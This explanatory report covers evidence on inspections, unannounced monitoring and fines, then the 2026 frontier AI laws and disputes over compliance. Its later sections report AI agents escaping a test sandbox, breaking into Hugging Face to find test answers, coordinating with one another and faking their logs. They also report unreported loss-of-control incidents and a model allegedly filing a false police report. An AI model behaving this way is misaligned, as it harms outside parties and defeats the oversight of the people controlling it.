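### Do inspections change behaviour?

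*Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 California workplaces that the state had randomly picked for a safety inspection with 409 similar ones that it could have picked but didn't. The inspected workplaces had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower compensation costs, according to Levine's (2012) testimony to Congress. The study found no loss of jobs or sales.

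The same three researchers later studied a federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) programme that targeted workplaces with very high injury rates. Between 2001 and 2010, OSHA used a lottery to choose which of 13,251 such workplaces to inspect in a given year. Arnold Ventures' *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections* reports that being selected reduced serious injuries by 3% over four years, or by 4% at the workplaces actually inspected. If inspections had no effect, a difference this large would occur by chance about 7% of the time, so the result just misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

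The federal estimate is probably more reliable because it comes from 13,251 workplaces rather than 818, so luck is less likely to have inflated it. The two studies counted different injuries, though, so one doesn't directly correct the other. About a quarter of the workplaces that weren't selected were also inspected within the next three years, which may have made the effect look smaller than it was. Even a 4% reduction looks like good value, since an inspection cost OSHA about $3,400 and prevented roughly 0.8 serious injuries, or about $4,250 per injury avoided.

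Extra inspections had less effect in Gujarat. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with an Indian regulator to double the inspection rate at some plants, and required it to choose the targets of the extra visits at random. They report that these plants were more than twice as likely as the others to be cited for breaking pollution standards, but their compliance improved only slightly.

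The likely reason is that the extra visits went to the wrong plants. When the regulator chose which plants to inspect, it visited half of them less than once a year and might visit those it expected to be dirtiest ten times. Duflo and colleagues estimate that inspections chosen by the regulator cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. That estimate comes from a simulation based on the experiment, which did not include a randomized comparison of the two methods. The researchers also found that the regulator knew rather little about which plants were polluting, so better information would have improved its choices further.

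Inspectors will catch more cheating per visit if they follow their suspicions than if they choose visits at random. A regulator with a small staff should therefore probably make only a minority of its checks random, to find out what the targeted ones miss.

The difference between California and Gujarat may also have to do with what inspectors find. An employer may be glad to hear about a dangerous machine because injuries cost it money, but a textile plant gains nothing from cleaner waste water unless someone will punish the plant for polluting.

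### What happens when firms know the date?

American counties where air pollution exceeds national limits face expensive restrictions on factories and road building. To save money, many monitoring stations have measured fine particles only every sixth day, on dates the EPA published a year ahead. According to the agency's 1993 figures, this cost about $21,000 per station a year, compared with $41,000 for daily measurement.

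Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite data from 2001 to 2013 to study the air around stations that measured pollution one day in six. Particle pollution was 1.6% lower on the days when the stations were measuring than on the other five. The gap was over 7% in counties that had recently come close to the legal limit, and almost zero in the same counties after a spell of clean air. It disappeared when a station closed permanently, and Zou found no such gap around stations that measured every day.

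Weather and business don't run on a six-day cycle, so the monitoring schedule is the obvious explanation. Local governments may have helped coordinate the response. In 346 cities and metropolitan areas, officials were 10% more likely to issue an air quality warning, which asks residents to pollute less, on days when the stations were measuring.

*Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (EPA Office of Inspector General, 2025) repeated the analysis with data from 2014 to 2020 and found mixed results. Pollution was about 9% higher on off days around stations that measured every third day, but the results were inconclusive for the every-sixth-day stations that Zou had studied. Pollution was also about 4% higher when daily stations were off, which a published calendar can't explain because those stations are supposed to run all the time.

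Local agencies may switch stations off when they expect bad air. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou designed a test of whether shutdowns coincide with the pollution alerts that counties issue from their own forecasts. A preliminary EPA analysis in 2022 found that 79 of 1,343 fine-particle stations were off more often on high-pollution days. This could have innocent causes, such as smoke clogging the equipment, and the EPA Office of Inspector General did not allege cheating at any particular station. The EPA has nevertheless agreed to restrict access to the schedule and to screen stations against other measurements.

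Keeping monitoring dates secret doesn't help if a firm can see the monitor's readings. In 2017 Texas gave a company readings from a nearby station every five minutes, and the company allegedly used them to adjust its emissions. Oklahoma had given one of the company's plants similar access but withdrew it after the same kind of allegation.

### Do other firms notice a sanction?

A fine can deter both the firm that pays it and other firms that hear about it. Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance*, separated these effects using monthly records from 217 large American pulp and paper mills. They compared how often mills broke their water pollution limits after a regulator fined one of them with the rate expected without the fine.

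In the year after a mill was fined, the probability of a violation fell by about 64% across the state. Mills that had only seen a neighbour fined responded almost as strongly as the fined mill. In an average month just over 2% of mills were in violation, so a state with 20 mills could expect about five violations a year, and one fine would prevent about three. In the second year the reduction shrank to 27%.

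The amount mattered much less. They estimate that doubling a fine would reduce violations by only about 7% more. This fits the view Becker reported that the chance of punishment matters more than its size. Formal orders and notices that carried no fine had no detectable effect, which is evidence against relying on the lower steps of Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid, at least where firms have no reason to expect a fine. These results also suggest that a single fine for an overdue clinical trial report could improve compliance more than the unused threat of $10,000 a day.

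The 64% figure needs some caution. Regulators don't issue fines at random, and a state that starts fining mills may be getting tougher in other ways that the statistics don't measure. Only eight of the 23 authorities in the sample imposed any fines for these violations.

The mills also reported their own discharges, so a fine might have led some of them to hide violations. Shimshack and Ward tested for this by checking whether reported compliance changed when an inspector was present, and found no sign of hidden violations. However, inspectors had to discuss each visit with the mill's managers beforehand, so a mill that hid violations at other times could have cleaned up for the visit and passed the check.

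Publicity can spread the news of a sanction further. In 2009 OSHA began sending local media and trade publications a press release whenever it fined a workplace at least $40,000, according to Safety+Health's *'Regulation by Shaming'*. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson 2020) measures the effect of this publicity by comparing what other employers did after fines just above and just below the cutoff. A $41,000 fine and a $39,000 fine probably punish similar breaches, but only the first led to a press release. The sample covers 150,000 inspections, according to IDP's *What are the impacts of disclosing workplace safety violations by companies?*.

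After a press release, other workplaces complied better and had fewer injuries. OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much. At $3,400 per targeted federal inspection, these would have cost about $714,000. The press release looks so effective by comparison partly because one more inspection achieves so little.

The method measures the effect only for fines near the cutoff, and the effect may not be the same everywhere. Johnson found evidence that employers acted to avoid trouble with their own workers. The American Economic Association notes in its summary of the study that the decline of unions and local newspapers might weaken the effect.

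### How far does this carry to a few large firms?

These results support using auditors who don't depend on the firm for money, checks the firm can't predict, and penalties its competitors hear about. Almost all the results come from industries with hundreds or thousands of similar sites, well-understood hazards and numerical limits. Regulators of aircraft, robotaxis or frontier models deal with a handful of large companies whose products are new and differ from one another.

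The finding about visible penalties probably carries over best to developers. Paper mills changed their behaviour because they learned from a neighbour's fine that the regulator was willing to act, and in an industry of five companies, every legal department will read about a fine on one of them. But the effect on the mills wore off within a couple of years. A regulator of five companies may go longer than that without proving a breach, and its reputation for toughness would fade.

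A large company is harder to surprise, because it will notice an inspector at the door and may have staff whose job is to deal with regulators. The regulator can still choose without warning which records, recordings or tests to ask for, as long as the company has to keep them all.

The gap is widest in auditing. Gujarat's rechecks worked because two engineers who sample the same chimney should get similar numbers, so a large difference points to a false report. But two competent reviewers of a safety case may honestly disagree. If a regulator paid the first for agreeing with the second, it would reward good guesses about a colleague's opinion. Paying auditors for accuracy makes sense only for the parts of an audit that someone else can repeat, such as checking whether the company ran a test and reported the result correctly.

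There may also be too few auditors to assign at random, whereas the Gujarat trial drew on 42 audit firms in its first year. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, but this also gives the two more time to become friendly. A few specialist auditors with a few rich clients would resemble China's six monitoring firms more than Gujarat's market, and they would probably want consulting work from the companies they audit. A regulator could forbid such work, but Fisman and colleagues speculate that a similar ban in China might have discouraged firms from bidding to run the stations.

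The studies also show little about disasters. They cover breaches and injuries common enough to measure, and a company that cuts its routine violations by two-thirds has not necessarily made a rare catastrophe less likely. Boeing, for example, could have had an excellent record on minor paperwork and still misled the FAA about MCAS.

A regulator of a small industry can't simply run its own version of the Gujarat trial either. Suppose it picks three of six companies at random for a new kind of audit. There are only 20 ways to choose them, so even if the audit had no effect, the chosen three would turn out to be the best behaved one time in 20. Any less clear-cut result would be uninformative.

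The regulator could learn more by randomising within each company. For example, it could draw 200 of a company's routine test reports at random for outside rechecking, and tell the company about half of the rechecks before it writes the reports and about the rest only after it submits them. If the reports written under warning contained clearly fewer errors, the regulator would know that the company is more careful, or more honest, when it expects a check.

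## Which rules now govern the release of frontier AI models?

As of December 2026, no AI law in the United States or the European Union requires developers to get official approval before releasing a frontier model. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that rely mainly on disclosure. The EU also requires developers to test their most capable models, and it can restrict a model after release. The US federal government has no statute on frontier models, but in June 2026 it made Anthropic take two models off the market.

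### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning. A developer comes under the act once it starts a training run that it intends to take past that threshold. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training, so 30,000 of them would take a little over three months to reach the threshold.

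Most of the duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", meaning a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. It must publish a frontier AI framework, which describes how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if the model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading its developer's or user's control.

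SB 53 requires the framework to address ten topics, including danger thresholds, the security of unreleased models and the company's response to incidents. The company decides what to promise on each topic. Several developers had already published such policies voluntarily, but SB 53 lets the state penalise a company for not following its own.

The company can also rewrite its promises, which weakens the law. Suppose its framework rules out releasing a model that scores above 60% on a test of bioweapons knowledge until certain safeguards are ready. If the model scores 70% and the company releases it anyway, it has broken the law. If it first raises the threshold to 75%, it can release the model legally. It must publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days, but no official has to approve the justification.

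SB 53 requires developers to publish a transparency report on each new or substantially modified frontier model before or when they release it. In the report, large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. The law does not require any particular test or any outside evaluator. Developers may redact trade secrets and security details, but must describe what they removed and keep the full version for five years.

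Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. This is one of the more useful parts of the act, because a company may use a model internally for months before releasing it.

### What California learns after release

A developer has 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Four kinds of event count:

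- someone steals, alters or gains access to the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk actually causes harm;
- the developer loses control of the model, and this causes death or injury;
- the model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

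Only the last of these categories can cover a near miss. Under SB 53, a company would not have to report the theft of a model's weights if nobody had yet been hurt. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, amendments narrowed some of the categories to incidents that cause harm. This threshold is much higher than NHTSA's, which requires a company to report a crash if an airbag goes off.

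California's SB 53 gives some protection to insiders like those who exposed Theranos and explained VW's defeat device. It covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents. An engineer in another team has to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. A developer may not retaliate against a covered employee who tells the state attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act. If the employee shows that the disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the company has to prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it a monthly update.

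Only the attorney general can seek penalties, and the maximum is $1 million per violation. An earlier version of the bill allowed $10 million, according to the committee's analysis. A developer with revenue of $40 billion a year takes in $1 million in about 13 minutes, so the penalty (F) in Becker's formula is very small unless a court finds many violations. The act does not specify how to count violations, which is also uncertain in the case of xAI's turbines. A misleading transparency report might be one violation, or one for every day it stays online.

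SB 53 also requires smaller frontier developers to report incidents and publish basic facts about their models, but it sets no civil penalty for those that don't. The law separates large developers from smaller ones by revenue, which is a poor test because a start-up can raise billions of dollars and train a frontier model before it sells anything.

### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois copied most of SB 53, including the 10²⁶ threshold, the $500 million line and the definition of catastrophic risk. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, describes all three laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. They differ mainly in deadlines, enforcement and audits:

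| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties a year later |
| Incident reports go to | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Normal deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Statement on file before operating | Not required | Required, renewed every two years | Required, renewed yearly |
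| Whistleblower section | Yes | No | Yes |
| Outside audit | No | No | Yearly |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

The final text of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act contains no ban on dangerous releases. An earlier version, which the legislature passed in June 2025, would have barred releases that posed certain risks, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Even that version would not have created a permit regime, because the developer would have made the first judgement about its own model. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing with legislators to amend it, and signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

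Unlike California, New York has a regulator that can add to the rules. The new office can require further reporting and publication by regulation, so it could, for example, ask for more information after an incident without new legislation. It also has more control over when developers submit their quarterly summaries of internal risks. In California, a developer can switch to another reasonable schedule by notifying the state, but the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires the office to agree to the change. Large developers will fund the office in proportionate shares.

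New York's 72-hour deadline starts when the developer determines that an incident has happened, or when it learns enough to reasonably believe one has. This wording is tighter than California's. A company can't postpone the deadline by leaving its investigation unfinished if the attorney general can show what its staff knew and when.

One clause in New York's act is a registration requirement that resembles a permit. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement lists only the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the office does not assess any model before accepting it. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (2026) gives the penalty for failing to file as $1,000 a day, or $365,000 for a whole year. Illinois has nearly the same registration requirement.

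Moving its headquarters wouldn't free a developer from these laws. New York's covers any frontier model developed, deployed or operating even partly in the state, so a Texas company that serves customers in Manhattan has to comply. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have in effect set a national standard, since developers will offer their models in all of them. That seems right as long as the federal government leaves the laws in place. But *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, notes that the federal government has actively opposed state regulation of frontier AI.

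### The Illinois audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on 6 July 2026. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) notes that no other American jurisdiction requires an independent audit of AI developers' safety practices.

California and New York both considered an audit requirement. An earlier version of California's SB 53 required yearly audits starting in 2030, to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. New York's bill also initially required audits. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that an early amendment removed the requirement, but NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) reports that the state passed it and then dropped it after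 months of negotiation and heavy industry influence.

From 1 January 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to hire a third-party auditor every year. The auditor examines whether the developer has published an adequate framework, followed it and met its other disclosure duties. The auditor must have access to all materials reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents, but the developer can insist that they be read on its premises and restrict note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. State officials can ask for the report, but the developer may redact their copy too.

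Illinois has dealt with part of the problem the Gujarat trial exposed. The developer may not make the auditor's pay depend on the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. But the developer still chooses the auditor and can replace it the next year, and nobody repeats a sample of the auditor's checks. It is also unclear whether the ban on financial interests covers other business between the two. A consulting contract could have the same effect as the contracts Chinese cities gave to their air quality monitors.

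The audit is also limited to compliance. If a company's framework sets a reckless threshold and the company stays within it, an honest auditor should report that it complied. The law firm Akerman likens the Illinois act to federal securities law, which requires a company to disclose its risks but doesn't have the government decide whether its shares are a good investment. The comparison fits all three states, with the important difference that people at risk from a catastrophic accident can't opt out, as an investor can after reading a prospectus.

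*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report by Scott Singer and others for the Carnegie Endowment, takes a more favourable view. It argues that AI changes so fast that governments may fix bad rules in place if they act early, and may leave people exposed if they wait. Laws like SB 53 rely on companies' technical knowledge for now and collect evidence for better rules later. This is a reasonable defence of starting with disclosure, but it depends on the states receiving enough information to learn from, which the narrow definition of an incident makes less likely.

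### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold. The European Commission can also designate a model below that level because of its capabilities, and a developer can argue that a model above it should not be classified this way. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will.

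The duties for these models began on 2 August 2025. Developers must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing (trying to make it misbehave), reduce any systemic risks they find, protect it against theft and keep technical documentation. The AI Act itself requires testing, whereas SB 53 requires a company to follow whatever plan it has published. The developer still runs the tests. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

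The act leaves the details to a voluntary code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. A developer that signs it agrees to send a report on each model, by the time the model goes on the market, to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The code also calls for independent outside evaluators in most cases. A developer that doesn't sign has to show another way that it meets the act's requirements.

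After release, developers must report serious incidents without undue delay. A serious incident is one that leads to harm such as a death, serious property damage or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* points out that the duty depends on this single definition, whose scope is uncertain. Legislators wrote the definition for AI systems that cause harm in use, so it is hard to apply to a model that breaks into another company's computers during a test. The code of practice is clearer, since it gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving the model.

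For the first year the Commission could not penalise anyone for breaking these rules. Its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, and they form a sequence:

1. It can demand documents and information from a developer. It sent its first such requests in August.
2. If the answers are insufficient, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts, and it can require access to the model for this purpose.
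3. It can require the developer to comply with the act, to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
4. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The third power is the closest to California's suspension of Cruise, because it lets the Commission remove a product from a market of about 450 million people. The fine is also much larger than those in the American states. For the developer with revenue of $40 billion, 3% would be $1.2 billion. The Commission can also fine a company for giving incorrect information or refusing access, without first proving that the model is dangerous.

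The AI Office may be limited more by its staffing than by its legal authority. The Commission put the office's workforce at a little over 125 people in 2025. They also handle research policy, support for European industry and international work, so the group able to evaluate a frontier model is much smaller.

### What the federal government did in June 2026

In early June 2026, the White House issued an executive order, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security" (Khan, 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). The order called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release, and it expressly disclaimed any licensing requirement. An executive order directs federal agencies and can't by itself require a private company to hand over a model, so without a statute the framework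 had to be voluntary.

Anthropic launched a new model for general use, Claude Fable 5, on 9 June. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force the company to withdraw its two most advanced models. They returned on 1 July.

The legal basis was different from that of the order. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department can require a licence to send a controlled product or technology abroad, or to release controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States. A developer that offers a model online has customers in many countries and rarely knows their nationality, so the only practical way to obey a restriction may be to withdraw the model from everyone.

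The reach of this law is debatable. Congress wrote it to keep sensitive goods and knowledge from foreign adversaries, and the department's older guidance distinguished between sending software abroad and letting a foreign customer use it over the internet. A developer would struggle to get a court to settle the question, because the 2018 act exempts these decisions from most of the usual grounds for challenging a federal agency. Few companies would disobey to test the law's limits, because wilful violations are crimes punishable by up to 20 years in prison.

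In a third kind of case, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, though it was legally free to refuse. The DMV had used the same approach when it asked Cruise to halve its fleet. In both cases, the company knew that the agency had a much harsher measure available.

The government has not published the testing framework, so outsiders can't tell which models it covers, what officials test for, or what result would lead them to object.

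### Is the federal system licensing in practice?

Government approval is arguably now required in practice. The government took Anthropic's best models off the market three days after a launch, so every other developer knows that releasing without its approval is risky. A company with a launch planned and customers waiting will probably submit its model early and wait for a signal, whatever the order calls the process.

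The administration's position rests on the order's wording, which makes access voluntary, so a developer that declines breaks no rule. If officials do nothing, the model goes on sale, whereas a permit regime would require approval first. The Commerce Department also acted only against particular models from one company and restored them in less than three weeks. Governments have long been able to stop the sale of a specific product on security grounds without anyone describing the whole industry as licensed.

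Both views are partly right. The administration is describing what the law requires, while those who call the framework licensing are describing what a sensible company would now do. If a leading developer released a powerful model without offering early access and faced no consequences, that would show the framework is voluntary in practice as well as in name. So far, the public evidence consists of one forced withdrawal and one restricted launch, which is enough to make developers cautious but not to establish a settled rule.

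### Which of these is a permit regime?

| Rule | Needed before release | Official power to stop a model | Permit regime? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Published framework and transparency report | None in the act | No |
| New York and Illinois laws | Much the same, plus a disclosure statement | None in the acts | No, registration and disclosure |
| EU AI Act | Notification, testing and documentation | Restriction, withdrawal or recall | No, but similar powers after release |
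| Federal testing framework | Nothing compulsory | None of its own | No |
| Export controls | A licence, if Commerce requires one | Denial of the licence | Yes, for exports it controls |

Export control is the only true permit regime on the list. The Commerce Department decides whether to grant a licence on grounds of national security and foreign policy, and Congress did not design the regime to judge whether a model is safe for the public. A developer can't earn a licence with a safety case or a record of test miles, as a robotaxi company can in California. A model could meet the department's criteria and still endanger Americans in ways unrelated to foreign adversaries.

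The EU comes closest to a permit regime for safety, but it puts the burden of proof on the regulator rather than the developer. California's DMV, by contrast, can refuse a driverless permit because a company's safety case does not convince it. The European Commission has to discover a problem, gather evidence and then order the model off the market, while customers keep using it. If its evaluation took three months and developers released a new model every two months, the Commission would often be ruling on a model that its developer had already replaced.

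The federal government can stop a model much faster, but it offers developers less certainty than a permit would. A company with a DMV permit knows which roads its cars may use and which changes need fresh approval. An AI developer that gives the government 30 days of access has no published standard to meet, and the order would not prevent the Commerce Department from acting against the model after release.

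## Where have frontier developers fallen outside those rules, or been accused of breaking them?

By early December 2026, no court had ruled that a frontier developer had broken SB 53 or the EU AI Act. Watchdogs and California's attorney general have made serious accusations, mostly against OpenAI, which disputes them. Other conduct that worries critics falls outside the rules. For example, OpenAI lost control of its AI agents in the year's best-known accident and did not have to report it to California.

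### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks in many steps without waiting for instructions. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack and had switched off the filters that normally stop them from attacking computers. It ran them in a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only link to the outside was an internal service that fetched software.

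The agents exploited an unknown flaw in that service and moved through OpenAI's research network to a machine with internet access. They then broke into Hugging Face, partly with stolen credentials, apparently to find the answers to the test or learn how OpenAI was scoring it. Mission Local reports that about 1,200 agents found a message board they could use to coordinate, that about 700 joined the attack, and that agents faked parts of their activity logs.

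The attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days, and the agents accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its own test.

### Why California did not require a report

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The act has four categories of critical safety incident:

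| What SB 53 counts | The break-in |
|---|---|
| Access to or theft of model weights "that results in death or bodily injury" | No reported injuries |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | Far below 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage |
| Loss of control "causing death or bodily injury" | OpenAI lost control, but with no reported injuries |
| Deceiving the developer to get around its controls, outside a test "designed to elicit this behavior", in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk | Agents faked logs, but during a test |

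Only the last category leaves much room for argument. KQED reads the exception for tests as covering what OpenAI was doing. The California Legislature's *Labor Code section 1107*, which repeats the categories for whistleblowers, has a narrower exception. It exempts a test designed to make the model deceive its developer, whereas OpenAI designed this one to measure hacking, and the faked logs were not part of the assignment. But OpenAI would have had to report the deception only if it showed "materially increased catastrophic risk", and people can reasonably disagree about whether cheating on a hacking test does. Snow's conclusion is defensible, though the text does not require it.

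Legislators could have set a lower threshold than injury, as they did in the whistleblower section, where the category for stolen or altered weights also includes "damage to, or loss of, property". That wording would not have covered the Hugging Face incident either, because the agents took another company's data.

The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is a sensible reason to exclude a stolen laptop or a phishing email, but a weaker one here, because the developer's own models attacked someone else's computers. Such an attack is close to the autonomous cyberattack that SB 53 lists among its catastrophic risks. The law also missed the incidents that Anthropic and Meta disclosed soon afterwards, in which their systems gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computers.

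A report would not necessarily have informed the public, since SB 53 requires developers only to tell the state. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the break-in. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024, and his office replied that legislators had designed SB 53 so they could update it as threats changed.

### What OpenAI asked California to change

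On 21 August OpenAI asked for an update to SB 53, which it had lobbied against a year earlier. It wanted the act to cover models still in training or evaluation, and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents. *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company defined such incidents narrowly, as a model getting past another organisation's security and exposing its confidential data. OpenAI also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout a model's development.

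This definition would have covered the Hugging Face attack. It would probably not cover agents that break into the developer's own systems, because no third party is involved, or agents that do harm without breaking into anything. For example, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that an Anthropic model sent a false report to the Philadelphia police.

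Critics suspected a commercial motive. Darren Kimura, whose company sells AI control systems, said that extra monitoring would cost smaller developers more than they could easily afford and so protect OpenAI from competition. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) points out that OpenAI had made the same argument in 2025, when it was asking for fewer state rules. Kimura also thought the safeguards might be necessary. A self-interested proposal can still be a good one, so the narrow definition is a better reason for scepticism than the motive.

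### The disputed safeguards in February

Under SB 53, a large developer must follow the safety framework it publishes. In February 2026, The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, first accused OpenAI of breaking this rule, over a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex.

OpenAI had rated the model "high" risk for cybersecurity under its safety policy at the time, the Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project argued that this rating required safeguards against the model deceiving its operators or sabotaging research, and that OpenAI had released it without them. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it required these safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods. OpenAI did not believe this model could, but conceded that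 it had no definitive way to measure that ability and relied on indirect tests.

Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project added that OpenAI should have clarified any ambiguity before the release. Like Uber in 2016, OpenAI adopted the reading that let it go ahead, but OpenAI had also written the rule it was interpreting. The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

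### The missing risk tiers

In May, OpenAI published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and designated it as the framework SB 53 requires. It covers four risks: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It defines three tiers of increasing danger for each risk except manipulation. A model reaches tier 3 for loss of control if, for example, its developer can no longer rely on monitoring to detect whether the model is evading human control.

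The Midas Project says that OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September without assigning any of them a tier. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the safety documents for these models do not mention the tiers. OpenAI did publish assessments under the older Preparedness Framework, including a "critical" cybersecurity rating for Astra. But according to the Midas Project, that framework does not assess loss of control, the danger that the Hugging Face attack had just demonstrated.

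OpenAI says it is "confident" that it complies with SB 53. It calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach, and the newer document an explanation of how its practices match legal requirements.

The wording gives each side some support. OpenAI commits to using tiers "where appropriate and practicable" and calls most of its loss-of-control tiers exploratory. It promises to publish "details of these assessments" when a model launches, which need not include a tier number. But it also says that it currently estimates the severity and probability of harm from loss of control, and that it reviews the tiers for every risk category before accepting the remaining risk. If it did this for Astra, it is hard to see why the published details contain no such assessment. Skipping this work would be a more serious breach than leaving a tier number out of a document.

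Outsiders can't tell which of these happened. Even if a court agreed with the Midas Project and counted each release as one violation, the maximum penalty under SB 53 would be $3 million.

### California's suit against OpenAI

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment, ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, and misled the public about its safeguards. The state calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable".

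According to the complaint, OpenAI acknowledged to investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that OpenAI had published only 27 of these incidents. The state also accuses the company of stonewalling by answering subpoenas with blog posts, public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and by refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

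OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the suit seemed to "single out OpenAI" for a problem that all the major AI labs had found. He said the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general and would continue to. Pusateri did not dispute the figure of 80 in the parts of his statement quoted in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026).

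Publishing a third of the incidents does not in itself break SB 53, which requires no public list. It could be unlawful if OpenAI led people to believe the list was complete, or if its assurances about safe testing were false. Some of the unpublished incidents may be minor, which OpenAI could show by describing them. Until it does, the 27 it chose to publish are weak evidence about the rest.

Bonta did not bring the case under SB 53's own penalty clause. He used two older laws:

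- The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices.
- The law on public nuisance covers interference with rights that a community shares.

Under these laws, the state does not have to show that anyone died or was injured. It can challenge how OpenAI tests models before release and any gap between what the company promised and what it did. If the state wins, the court could order OpenAI to change its testing as well as pay money. No official can order such a change under SB 53.

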